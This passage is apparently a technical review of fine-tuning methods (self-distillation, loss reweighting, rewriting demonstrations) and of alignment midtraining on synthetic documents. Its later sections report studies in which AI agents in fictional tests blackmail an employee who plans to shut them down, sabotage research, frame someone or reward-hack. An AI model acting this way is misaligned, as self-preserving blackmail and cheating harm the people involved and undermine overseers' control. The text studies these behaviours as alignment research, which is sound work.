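The teacher must therefore do the task well and stay close to the student. The researchers checked both conditions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a task that requires choosing the right call to a software tool. The model got 42 per cent of the calls right without demonstrations and 100 per cent with them. Copying could explain the perfect score, because the demonstration contains the right call, but the researchers read 50 of the teacher's explanations and judged the reasoning valid in all of them. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT on the same demonstrations.

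They then trained models on tool use, chemistry questions and medical questions. SDFT learned each task better than SFT did, and it was the only method they tested that avoided significant losses on six general benchmarks. When one model learned the three tasks in turn, SDFT kept the earlier skills, while SFT lost each skill soon after moving on to the next. On the chemistry questions, SDFT did worse than SFT in a model with 3 billion weights, but about 4 points better with 7 billion and 7 points better with 14 billion, presumably because small models learn less from an example in the prompt.

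SDFT can also add facts. The researchers trained the model on questions about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its pre-training data ended.

| Source of the facts | All details correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles alone | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| No training, right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

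An indirect question might be "Which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025?", which does not name a disaster. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model specific answers without reliably teaching it the facts behind them. That conclusion is too harsh, because the model trained with SFT answered 80 per cent of the indirect questions.

One of their experiments bears directly on exposure bias. On the tool task, they kept the demonstration-conditioned teacher but trained the student on a fixed set of the teacher's answers, either with the SFT loss or by matching the teacher's probabilities. Both methods did better than SFT on the original demonstrations and worse than SDFT. A better teacher therefore explains part of SDFT's advantage, and training on the student's own fresh text explains at least some of the rest. SDFT took about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times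 as long.

The student can pick up habits that make sense only for the teacher, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when it has been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly prevented this, but the same problem can affect reasoning. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) review work on maths in which the teacher sees a reference solution. A teacher that knows the answer rarely needs words such as "wait" and "maybe", so the student learns to drop them, although it still needs to hesitate and try alternatives. In one study they cite, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single attempt from 71.9 to 73.4 per cent, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6 to 78.5 per cent. In another, models that reason at length lost up to 17 per cent of their accuracy. On their own tasks, however, Shenfeld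 and colleagues found that SDFT kept its advantage at up to 128 attempts.

### Moving an instruction into the weights

The same idea works for instructions. The older version, context distillation, collects a model's answers to prompts that include an instruction, then trains the model to give those answers without the instruction, as in the LessWrong experiment with pirate answers. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead let the student answer without the instruction and apply on-policy distillation with reverse KL from a teacher that has the instruction in its prompt. The teacher is usually a frozen copy of the original model, but it can be a larger one.

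They tested the method with long system prompts that other researchers had optimized for answering medical questions and for recognising harmful messages.

| Task and model | No prompt | Prompt | Context distillation | On-policy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Harmful messages, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
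| Harmful messages, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

The last two columns show accuracy without the prompt, so both kinds of training changed the model's native output distribution. Both also produced higher accuracy than prompting the original model. A student that matched a frozen teacher exactly would score the same as the teacher, so the training must do more than copy the prompt's effect, such as perhaps making the student more consistent. The on-policy version's lead over ordinary context distillation doesn't isolate the effect of exposure bias, because Ye and colleagues changed both the source of the prefixes and the direction of KL.

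They also had models write down lessons from their own attempts at maths problems and simple games, without being told the right answers, and then trained those lessons into the weights. On Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded 6.3 per cent of the time at first, 20.2 per cent with the lessons in its prompt, and 26.5 per cent after on-policy training, with the lessons no longer in the prompt. Its score on instruction following hardly changed.

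Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, found that repeating the instruction after training often does harm. They trained students in 14 combinations of model and task and then put the original instruction back in the prompt. Accuracy fell in eight of the combinations, where the instruction often turned right answers into wrong ones. In some others the instruction still helped, which suggests that the student had not fully absorbed it.

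The proposed cause is that the loss covers only the student's answers without the instruction. Training also changes the weights that produce its answers with the instruction, but nothing in the loss keeps those answers good. The proposed remedy adds a term that pulls the student's predictions with the instruction towards its predictions without it. With this term, the share of right answers that the instruction made wrong fell in 12 of the 14 combinations, by 7.2 percentage points on average. Trained and prompted behaviour can therefore interfere with each other, so a developer who keeps an old system prompt as a safeguard should test the model with it.

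### Rewriting the demonstrations

A developer can also leave the SFT loss alone and change the text. The simplest way is to show the model each question with its answer and ask for a solution in its own words. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, argue that such rewrites can look like the model's own writing to a person while still being unusual for the model. They measure this with

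$$\varphi = \log p + H,$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for a token and $H$ is its entropy at that point, meaning the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens it might choose. On text sampled from the model, $\varphi$ averages zero. On other text it is negative on average, by the KL divergence between the writer and the model. Most tokens in other people's text looked ordinary by this measure, and a few very unlikely ones accounted for most of the difference. This agrees with the token-shift study, in which an aligned model and its base model disagreed strongly at only a few positions.

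Their method, Hinted Decoding, combines two copies of the model as it writes. The imitator sees the question and the reference answer, while the plain copy sees only the question. Each token comes from a blend of their probabilities:

$$\log p_{\text{blend}} = (1-\lambda)\log p_{\text{imitator}} + \lambda \log p_{\text{plain}},$$

rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The weight $\lambda$ is the imitator's entropy times a constant, limited to the range from 0 to 1. With a constant of 3, an entropy of 0.02 gives the plain copy a weight of only 0.06, while an entropy of 0.5 gives it full control. The imitator thus decides where the reference answer leaves little doubt about the next token, such as the result of a calculation, and the plain copy decides where many wordings would do. Once the reasoning ends, the plain copy writes the final answer alone. If the reasoning has gone wrong,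 the final answer is then usually wrong as well, and the researchers can discard the example.

The researchers applied this to maths problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Each model tried every problem once. They kept its correct solutions and used Hinted Decoding only for the problems it got wrong. Plain SFT on R1's solutions lowered the competition maths score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 33.5 to 30.1 per cent. SFT on the mixed data raised it to 36.6 per cent, and SFT on simple rewrites raised it to 35.1 per cent.

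The model appears to have learned something from the rewritten solutions that it could not learn from its own samples. SFT on only its own correct solutions gave 33.9 per cent with one attempt per problem and 34.2 per cent with 16. SFT on the rewritten solutions scored two to three points higher, which is a modest gain.

In *Trajectory-Mixed Supervision* (TMS; Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers first run ordinary SFT and save ten checkpoints, each of which answers the training questions. They then train a fresh copy of the original model with the usual SFT loss. A quarter of the training targets are the original demonstrations, and the rest are the checkpoints' answers. The method uses no reward or correctness check. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, as a test of forgetting.

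| Training | Competition maths | School science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 66.9% |
| SFT on demonstrations | 62.4% | 42.3% |
| SFT on the original model's answers | 57.1% | 51.4% |
| SFT on the final checkpoint's answers | 61.9% | 48.3% |
| SFT on the mixture | 62.8% | 65.4% |
| RL (GRPO) | 63.5% | 66.7% |

The mixture learned as much maths as SFT and forgot almost as little as RL. The third row is also consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that the model's own stored samples don't prevent forgetting. It isn't clear why the mixture works. It may be because the checkpoints' answers lie between the original model's own answers and the demonstrations, or because ten checkpoints supply many different answers to each question, which makes it harder for training to concentrate on one.

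Khan and colleagues blame forgetting on a growing mismatch between the changing model and its fixed targets, which they track through the loss on held-out demonstrations. Their figures only partly support this. In a run of 5,000 updates, the held-out loss fell until update 1,000 and then rose. Accuracy on school science dropped from 66.9 to 45.2 per cent over the whole run, but two thirds of that drop came in the first 1,000 updates, while the held-out loss was still falling.

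### Giving unlikely tokens less weight

The cheapest approach keeps the original demonstrations and changes only the loss. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start by writing the SFT update as if it were RL on the model's own samples. For a demonstration $y^*$, the update is

$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

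SFT looks like RL with a reward for reproducing the demonstration exactly, divided by the model's probability of doing so. If the model would write the demonstration once in 1,000 attempts, that success counts 1,000 times. Wu and colleagues argue that this inflated reward makes SFT unstable and prone to overfitting. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels the division by multiplying each token's loss by the model's probability for that token. DFT treats this multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient.

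In-Distribution Fine-Tuning (IDFT), which Zhang and colleagues propose alongside Hinted Decoding, also takes account of how uncertain the model is. Both methods replace the token loss $-\log p$ with $-w\log p$, where

$$w_{\text{DFT}} = p, \qquad w_{\text{IDFT}} = p^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = e^{-\varphi}.$$

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer obscure trivia questions with "I do not know". At the start of an answer, the model gives "The" a probability of 0.90, "It" 0.08 and "I" 0.02. After "I do not", it gives "know" 0.90 and "have" 0.10. Training raises the logit of each token in the demonstration in proportion to $w(1-p)$, where $w$ is the weight on the token's loss and $p$ is the probability the model gives the token.

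| Method | Push towards "I" | Push towards "know" |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| DFT | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| IDFT | almost 0 | 0.09 |

SFT pushes about ten times as hard on "I" as on "know", while DFT pushes more than four times as hard on "know" as on "I". IDFT gives "I" almost no weight because the model puts most of its probability on a different opening. The entropy there is 0.38, so $\varphi$ is −3.5 and $\gamma$ is 34, which makes the weight $0.02^{34}$, or practically zero. If the model's probability had been spread over many openings, with an entropy of 5, the weight would have been 0.27, higher than DFT's.

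The table also shows that the SFT gradient on a logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude, however unlikely the token. Dividing by a tiny probability in the formula only compensates for how rarely the model would sample the demonstration, so it doesn't make the gradient explode.

In this example, the unlikely first token matters most. If the model starts with "I", the admission is very likely to follow, but if it starts with "The", it will probably invent an answer. DFT can still teach the model to start with "I", but slowly. In a simplified case with two possible tokens and equal step sizes, DFT needs about 12 times as many updates as SFT to raise a token's probability from 0.02 to 0.5, and nearly 1,000 times as many if the probability starts at 0.0001.

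DFT nevertheless beat SFT on average with each of the five models that Wu and colleagues trained on 100,000 maths solutions. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average score over five benchmarks rose from 21.3 per cent to 23.6 with SFT and 37.2 with DFT. This model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, so the fine-tuning may have mostly needed to strengthen abilities it already had.

Some of the gain may also come from concentrating probability on words the model already favours. Suppose the demonstrators write "so" 60 per cent of the time and "thus" 40 per cent, and the model already matches them. SFT would then not change the probabilities on average, but DFT would keep raising the probability of "so" because it gives more weight to the likelier word. Wu and colleagues tested at temperature 1, where a model with more concentrated probabilities makes fewer mistakes even if it has learned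 nothing new.

Later results for DFT are much less favourable. Zhang and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, since smaller loss weights otherwise act like a lower learning rate, and tested at temperature 0.3. When they trained the general Qwen2.5-7B base model on R1's solutions, SFT raised its competition maths score from 22.1 to 23.9 per cent, but DFT lowered it to 17.1. With the instruction-tuned version, both methods lowered the score by about 3 points. Reweighting evidently can't make up for demonstrations that are very unlike the model's own writing, which is why Zhang and colleagues also rewrite the data.

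### Preserving behaviour or changing it

The objection is most serious in the trivia example. A rule that discounts unlikely tokens treats new behaviours and mistakes in the data alike, since the model assigns both a low probability. Zhang and colleagues tested the trade-off by training only on tokens whose $\varphi$ was above a cut-off. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.7 per cent on six maths tests with a cut-off of −1, 59.1 per cent with −5, and 52.5 per cent with −10. Excluding moderately unlikely tokens removed some useful training data, but including nearly all unlikely tokens did more harm. In the trivia example, "I" has a $\varphi$ of −3.5, so the −5 cut-off, the best of these, would keep it.

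Unlike in SFT, the strength of the push towards a token in self-distillation depends on the teacher's predictions. If the teacher gives "I" a probability of 0.80 after seeing the demonstration, the push towards "I" with forward KL is 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78, nearly as strong as SFT's. If the demonstration raises the probability only to 0.05, the push is 0.03. The push therefore depends less on the student's old habits than on whether the model would behave differently after seeing the demonstration. This is how SDFT could teach the model facts it had never seen, since the teacher had those facts in its prompt.

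It also explains where SDFT fails. Shenfeld and colleagues found it hard to turn a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning, and they acknowledge that the method struggles to fundamentally change how a model generates text. A related method can switch a model to a mode it already has. In *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026), researchers trained models that can answer with or without written reasoning, pushing them away from a teacher that had seen a wrong solution. The models switched from answering directly to writing out their reasoning, but did no better than they already did in their reasoning mode.

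Sometimes the goal is to preserve a habit the model already has. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical answers that contained no written reasoning. SFT made it write less and lowered its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent. SDFT kept most of the reasoning and raised accuracy to 43.7 per cent.

Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *ISDFT*, control how far each update asks the student to move. Their target $Q$ lies between the student's distribution $P$ and the teacher's distribution $T$:

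$$Q(v) \propto P(v)^{1-\lambda}\,T(v)^{\lambda}.$$

The program chooses $\lambda$ separately at each token so that the target carries a set share of the information the demonstration provides. The share rises from a quarter to the whole during the first 150 updates. A second term in the loss keeps the student close to the original model. Even a quarter of the information can change the target a lot. For example, if all tokens other than "I" are grouped as one option, and the student assigns "I" a probability of 0.02 while the teacher assigns it 0.80, the target for "I" is 0.43.

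This bounded version, iSDFT, learned more than SDFT in seven of eight model and task combinations and equalled it in the eighth, with an average gain of 2.7 points. It also forgot less, as 73 per cent of its scores on general benchmarks either improved or fell by no more than half a point, compared with 52 per cent for the best rival. In tests on one model, the better learning came from the gradual target, and the better retention from the pull towards the original model. Limiting the size of each correction therefore need not prevent new learning. But because the target eventually becomes the full teacher, these results support starting with smaller corrections more than limiting them permanently.

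In their results, self-distillation worked poorly for OLMo3-7B-Think on the chemistry questions. The model scored 1.7 per cent before training, 13.6 per cent after SDFT and 17.1 per cent after iSDFT, while DFT reached 58.1 per cent. Plain SFT reached only 11.2 per cent, so training on the student's own text does not fully explain the low scores. The length limit may have contributed. The researchers stopped the student's training answers at 1,024 tokens, and a model that reasons at length may not have reached an answer by then. If so, self-distillation could not correct how it finishes. Across all the models and tasks, however, half of DFT's scores on general benchmarks fell by 5.75 points or more, and the largest drop was 41 points.

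*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) presents a theory that treats reasoning as a path through a network of steps, in which most moves are routine and a few are difficult. In this theory, the teacher in self-distillation gets hints about only the difficult moves, so training changes the student's choices at those points and leaves the rest alone. SFT changes the choice at every step of the demonstration.

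Under these assumptions, self-distillation learns a new task without forgetting old ones, but it keeps some of the routine errors the model started with. SFT can remove those errors and bring the chance of a correct path close to 1, but it also overwrites earlier solutions wherever the new demonstrations take a different path from the same step. A developer who wants to replace a habit that runs through the whole response therefore has a reason to prefer SFT, or to give the teacher hints about that habit too.

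The guarantee against forgetting assumes that related tasks never require different choices at the difficult steps, so it doesn't cover training a model to refuse a request it used to accept. Uemura and Suzuki also trained Qwen3-1.7B on algebra and then on probability. The model kept its algebra ability under self-distillation and lost much of it under SFT. However, the experiment let the teacher change its predictions only slightly, and only at steps where the student made a mistake, so it built in much of the localized change that the theory predicts.

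Their last result is that self-distillation can't correct a choice the student never has to make in training, and that if the student reaches a step only rarely, the amount of training needed grows at least in proportion to how rare the step is. A model can then score well on ordinary questions by solving them another way, but fail when it has to continue a half-finished solution that is already past the rare step. A test that always starts from the original question would miss this failure.

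## Training on documents and reasons to change what the model expects

No set of demonstrations covers every situation a model will meet. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant to be honest and harmless in chat, then gives it an email account and lets it work alone. Nothing in the fine-tuning data shows what to do if the assistant reads an email saying that the company is about to replace the assistant. According to the reversion-to-prior hypothesis, a model in such a situation falls back on its pre-trained prior and continues the text as similar texts usually continue. Stories in which a company is about to switch off an AI often end with the AI doing harm.

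If this is right, a developer could either change the prior by training on suitable documents before the demonstrations, or help the demonstrations generalize further by including the reasons for each action. The hypothesis applies only where fine-tuning data is missing, so it is narrower than the claim that pre-trained tendencies override fine-tuning in general. It also differs from elasticity, which concerns what happens when further training disturbs a model.

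### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) applied the hypothesis to the company's Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic tests its models in fictional scenarios where an agent can protect itself or its goal by doing something unethical. In one, the agent reads emails showing that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

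The researchers considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether training in other skills had produced it as a side effect, or whether safety training had left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible, because nearly all the safety data at the time was ordinary chat in which the model had no tools.

In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude, although the rate of bad behaviour was still quite high with the name Claude. Safety training had evidently changed how the model plays Claude more than how it plays other AIs, but this doesn't show where the bad behaviour came from.

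A second experiment tests the prior more directly. The researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well, then fine-tuned it on general chat. They gave another copy of the base model the same fine-tuning without the stories. The stories reduced misaligned actions considerably, although they were not about blackmail or the other test scenarios.

The case against the other two explanations is weaker. It rests partly on models having kept improving during RL, even without special documents. But the RL tasks were aimed at harmlessness, so we can't tell from this improvement whether training in coding or other skills had contributed to the problem.

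### Demonstrations that include reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried demonstrating the right behaviour in scenarios like the tests. They had Claude invent scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI refused to act unethically. SFT on these transcripts lowered the average rate of misaligned actions only from 22 to 15 per cent across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

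They then generated new replies to such scenarios with an extra system prompt, which they removed before training, as in context distillation. The most effective prompt told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. The AI again declined the unethical option, but spent more of its reply giving its reasons. In one transcript, it explains that changing performance data would be falsification, that its managers' measure is unfair, and that it should therefore object through proper channels. Training on these replies cut misaligned actions to about 3 per cent.

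The best data looked much less like the tests. In the "difficult advice" set, the user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. For example, a power grid's security architect asks how much of the network its automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to choose a number, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests letting the software act alone only where its actions are easy to reverse.

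| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None of these sets | – | 22% |
| AI declines the unethical option | 30 million | 15% |
| AI declines and discusses its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| AI advises a user on a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the step that rewrites prompts | – | 2% |
| Advice, without the step that rewrites replies | – | 19% |

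Training on the advice set worked as well as training on a set 28 times its size. The model trained on the advice set also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour than the models trained on test-like scenarios. This is good evidence that the training changed the model's free generation on prompts unlike those it was trained on, since the training conversations contained no agent acting alone.

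After Claude drafted a reply, a second instance rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the advice set barely helped (last row). The researchers conclude that reasons matter more than actions. That is plausible, but rewriting can improve the advice as well as the explanation, so the experiment doesn't fully separate their effects. The explanations are in the text the user can read, because the researchers turned off the model's hidden reasoning in all these datasets.

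Training on test-like scenarios can also make the test a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training data it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

### Documents about the constitution

The other remedy is to change the prior. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write documents that might have appeared in the pre-training data of a well-behaved model, including blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discuss the constitution. They added about 12,000 stories, many about ordinary difficult conversations, whose narration describes how an AI character thinks through a decision and handles criticism. At best, this training lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The rate was still falling as the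 collection grew to 350 million tokens.

Models trained on documents recalled more facts about the constitution, and made up fewer, than models trained on chats containing the same information. The researchers made the chats by turning each document into a question and an answer. They suggest that models already learn most of their facts from documents, whereas training on chat answers might only teach a model that the assistant invents things when asked about this subject. The difference between the two formats was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

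Models that recalled more of the constitution also blackmailed less, even though the fine-tuning that followed training on the documents used only a small amount of general chat. This suggests that the models did more than memorize the text. But they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this difference, so the training had not fully taught the model to answer as the character the documents describe.

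To test whether the improvement lasts, the researchers trained four versions of a small model. One had only general SFT. The other three trained first on constitution documents, then on either general data, harmlessness data, or answers about the model's own values. All four then underwent RL on tasks that target harmlessness. The advantage of the documents and the high-quality chat data survived RL, and the researchers report that both combined well with it.

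This RL encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents, so it doesn't show that the effect would survive rewards that favour bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage cheating. They also note that their tests cover only some kinds of misconduct, that most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, that other developers might get different results, and that nobody fully understands why the documents work better than chat.

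A related experiment supports the idea of a gap. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary safety tasks in RL, without changing the users' requests. The tools were never useful, but models improved somewhat faster on the agent tests. Making training look a little more like agent work evidently helped safety training carry over.

### Model spec midtraining

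Documents can also change what a model learns from the same demonstrations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Spec Midtraining* that demonstrations usually fit several explanations. A model trained on chats in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie might learn to prefer things that are cheap and easy to find, American things, or just certain cheeses.

Their method adds a stage of midtraining on documents that discuss a model spec, a written description of the behaviour the developer wants and the reasons for it. They wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences but different reasons for them, affordability in one and a liking for American culture in the other. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one of the specs, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese chats. Afterwards, the model trained on the affordability spec preferred cheaper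 art, clothes and transport, and the other gave more pro-American opinions on economic and cultural questions.

For a more serious test, they wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also borrows Buddhist ideas about accepting impermanence. They trained two Qwen models on documents about this spec, then on single exchanges that followed it, and tested them in the role of a company email agent that discovers it may be replaced.

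| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, harmful actions | Qwen3-32B, harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| SFT with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then SFT with written reasoning | 5% | 7% |

Training on the documents alone and fine-tuning alone both fell well short of the combined result. Midtraining followed by SFT without written reasoning also did better than SFT with written reasoning.

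The advantage depends on how much fine-tuning follows. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. With midtraining, Qwen3 needed about a tenth as many examples with written reasoning to reach the same result. With the largest sets, SFT with written reasoning matched midtraining on Qwen3, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. Either enough demonstrations had made the documents unnecessary, or the test had become too easy to show a remaining difference.

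They also tested whether the reasons in the spec matter by comparing three versions with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added more detailed rules to reach about the same total length as the version with reasons. Both additions reduced harmful actions, but reasons did more to stop the model from twisting a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20 per cent of the time with the rules alone, 12 per cent with extra rules and 2 per cent with reasons.

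### Text about AI in pre-training

If a model learns what to expect of AI from its pre-training text, changing that text should change its behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Each test question described a situation and offered a safe and a harmful action. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45 per cent of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31 per cent, and adding documents about AIs that chose well, which made up about 1 per cent of the training text, lowered it to 9 per cent.

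After identical SFT and preference training, and with a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the model with the added documents chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model without them. The documents described situations like those in the questions, which could exaggerate the improvement, but the rate also fell on questions with no matching documents, from 40 to 6 per cent. Adding the documents only at the end of training worked nearly as well.

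This persistence fits the gap hypothesis, because the safety examples in the later training were mostly about misuse and toxic content, while the questions were about deception and seeking power. But choosing between two written options is far easier than behaving well as an agent, and the later training didn't include the kind of RL that produces reasoning models.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) includes both of these missing tests. OpenAI trained models about the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same documents, describing either good or bad AIs, and then gave them SFT and RL in maths, coding and other reasoning. The two kinds of document still had opposite effects on the original questions, but the effects were smaller. In broader chat tests, models trained on either kind behaved about equally well, and on average better than a model trained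 on neither. In agent tests, the averages of all three were indistinguishable. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, however the AIs in them behaved.

This post-training included no safety training, which left the gap as wide as possible, yet the documents did not determine how the model behaved in it. However, OpenAI tested only one type of document, and none explained a spec.

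### What 164 examples can undo

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) present the main challenge to these methods in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can either follow a Charter, which ranks qualified crews by rules such as who has had the fewest voyages this year, or maximize profit by hiring the cheapest crew. Since the world is fictional, the model can't have read about the Charter in pre-training.

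The main model was GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights. It trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the Charter, dispatchers who maximize profit, or unrelated subjects. After general instruction training, the researchers fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments. In the basic version, the Charter and profit always favored the same crew, so the demonstrations did not show which one mattered. The researchers then tested the model on voyages where the two conflicted. The table shows how often it chose the Charter's crew.

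| Fine-tuning examples | Charter documents | Unrelated documents | Profit documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 164 favour profit, the rest ambiguous | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| 164 favour the Charter, the rest ambiguous | 92% | 77% | 38% |
| All favour the Charter | 98% | 98% | 92% |

When the examples were ambiguous, the documents almost completely determined the choice. Replacing 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured profit cut the Charter's share from 90 to 13 per cent. Increasing midtraining to a billion tokens raised the share only to 17 per cent.

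The result is less strange than the figure of 2 per cent suggests. "Maximize profit" fits all 8,192 fine-tuning examples, while "follow the Charter" fails on 164. The other 8,028 fit both rules equally well, so those 164 are the only evidence fine-tuning provides for choosing between them. A further experiment is harder to explain in this way. The documents lost most of their influence when 10 per cent of the examples favoured the Charter and 10 per cent favoured profit, although one might expect the documents to determine which rule the model follows when the fine-tuning evidence is balanced.

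A developer who only interviewed the model would have missed the reversal. The models fine-tuned with and without the 164 examples had equal knowledge of the Charter, recited it when asked how they would choose a crew, and gave answers that put rules before profit about equally often.

Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports the same gap between what a model can describe and how it behaves. Early versions of Gemini 3 Flash could list the traits described in the documents before they reliably showed them in conversation. Chat fine-tuning improved behaviour on all the alignment tests, and midtraining improved it on most. The team had trouble getting midtraining to work at all, and early attempts often damaged the model's other abilities.

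### Rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates

Midtraining is most useful if it can supply behaviour that the demonstrations leave out. To test whether it can, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that always followed the Charter but involved only five of its seven rules for choosing a crew. The midtraining documents covered all seven. On the other two rules, midtraining raised the share of correct choices from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in Gemma 3 27B. Both models still did much worse on these two rules than on the five demonstrated ones, where they were nearly perfect with or without the documents.

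Many of the documents also contained worked examples, which are demonstrations in another format. Replacing the examples for the two missing rules with the same amount of description made the gains smaller. In a separate test with Gemma 3 12B and ambiguous fine-tuning, the full set of documents raised Charter choices from 22 to 65 per cent, but documents with no worked examples raised them only to 37 per cent.

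The result was less favourable for a second invented subject, "Python 4", a fictional version of the programming language with eight unusual rules, such as writing "AND" in capitals. The documents taught all eight rules, but the programs used for fine-tuning needed only four. In tests, GLM-4.5-Air's use of the other four fell from 75 to 50 per cent after 1,024 fine-tuning examples, and a 12-billion-weight Gemma model's fell from 48 to 9 per cent. The examples contained no statement that these rules were false. The models may have fallen back on ordinary Python, which they knew from pre-training, or learned from the examples that a program can do without the missing rules.

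RL weakened the effect of midtraining further. The researchers tested this with a Gemma 4 model on ambiguous assignments. They report that Charter documents raised Charter choices by 34 points after SFT but by only 8 points after RL without written reasoning. The SFT increase appears to be about 20 points in their full results. With written reasoning, the documents had a moderate effect at first, and RL slightly reduced it. The model sometimes quoted the Charter in its reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew.

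### Repeating the spec experiments

The shipping world is artificial, so Baines and colleagues also repeated Li and colleagues' experiments. They confirmed the main result with the email agent, then replaced 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples with ones that went against the spec. Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6 to 31 per cent with midtraining, and from 44 to 65 per cent without it. Midtraining still helped, but it did not make the model robust. The other 98 per cent of the examples demonstrated the intended behaviour, so ambiguity can't explain the increase. Qwen3 was less sensitive, and returned to its original rate only when 80 per cent of the examples went against the spec.

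The cheese result was less consistent. If the documents change what a model learns from the cheese chats, training on both should shift its answers by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers are pro-American at first, 55 per cent after the documents alone, 45 per cent after the chats alone, and 70 per cent after both. The separate gains of 15 and 5 points total 20, but the combined gain is 30, so the extra effect is 10 points. Across six models and two values, Baines and colleagues found a clear extra effect in six of twelve cases, a marginal one in another, and none in the remaining five. In three models, the documents about America had a stronger effect without the cheese chats than with them.

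### Does the prior dominate fine-tuning?

The shipping results contradict any general claim that it does. When every demonstration favoured the Charter, even a model trained on 190 million tokens about maximizing profit followed the Charter 92 per cent of the time. Its prior had a large effect when the demonstrations were ambiguous but very little when they were clear. The convergence in Li and colleagues' experiment is further evidence against the claim.

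A prior formed over trillions of tokens may be harder to displace than one from midtraining. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested a case where the two conflict. They trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (earning rewards by exploiting flaws in a task) as acceptable, aiming to prevent emergent misalignment by breaking the association between cheating and bad character. They then used RL on tasks with such flaws. The models spoke favourably of reward hacking but still became broadly misaligned. Telling the model during RL that the cheating was acceptable prevented this misalignment. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add new associations with predictable results but do not easily override existing ones.

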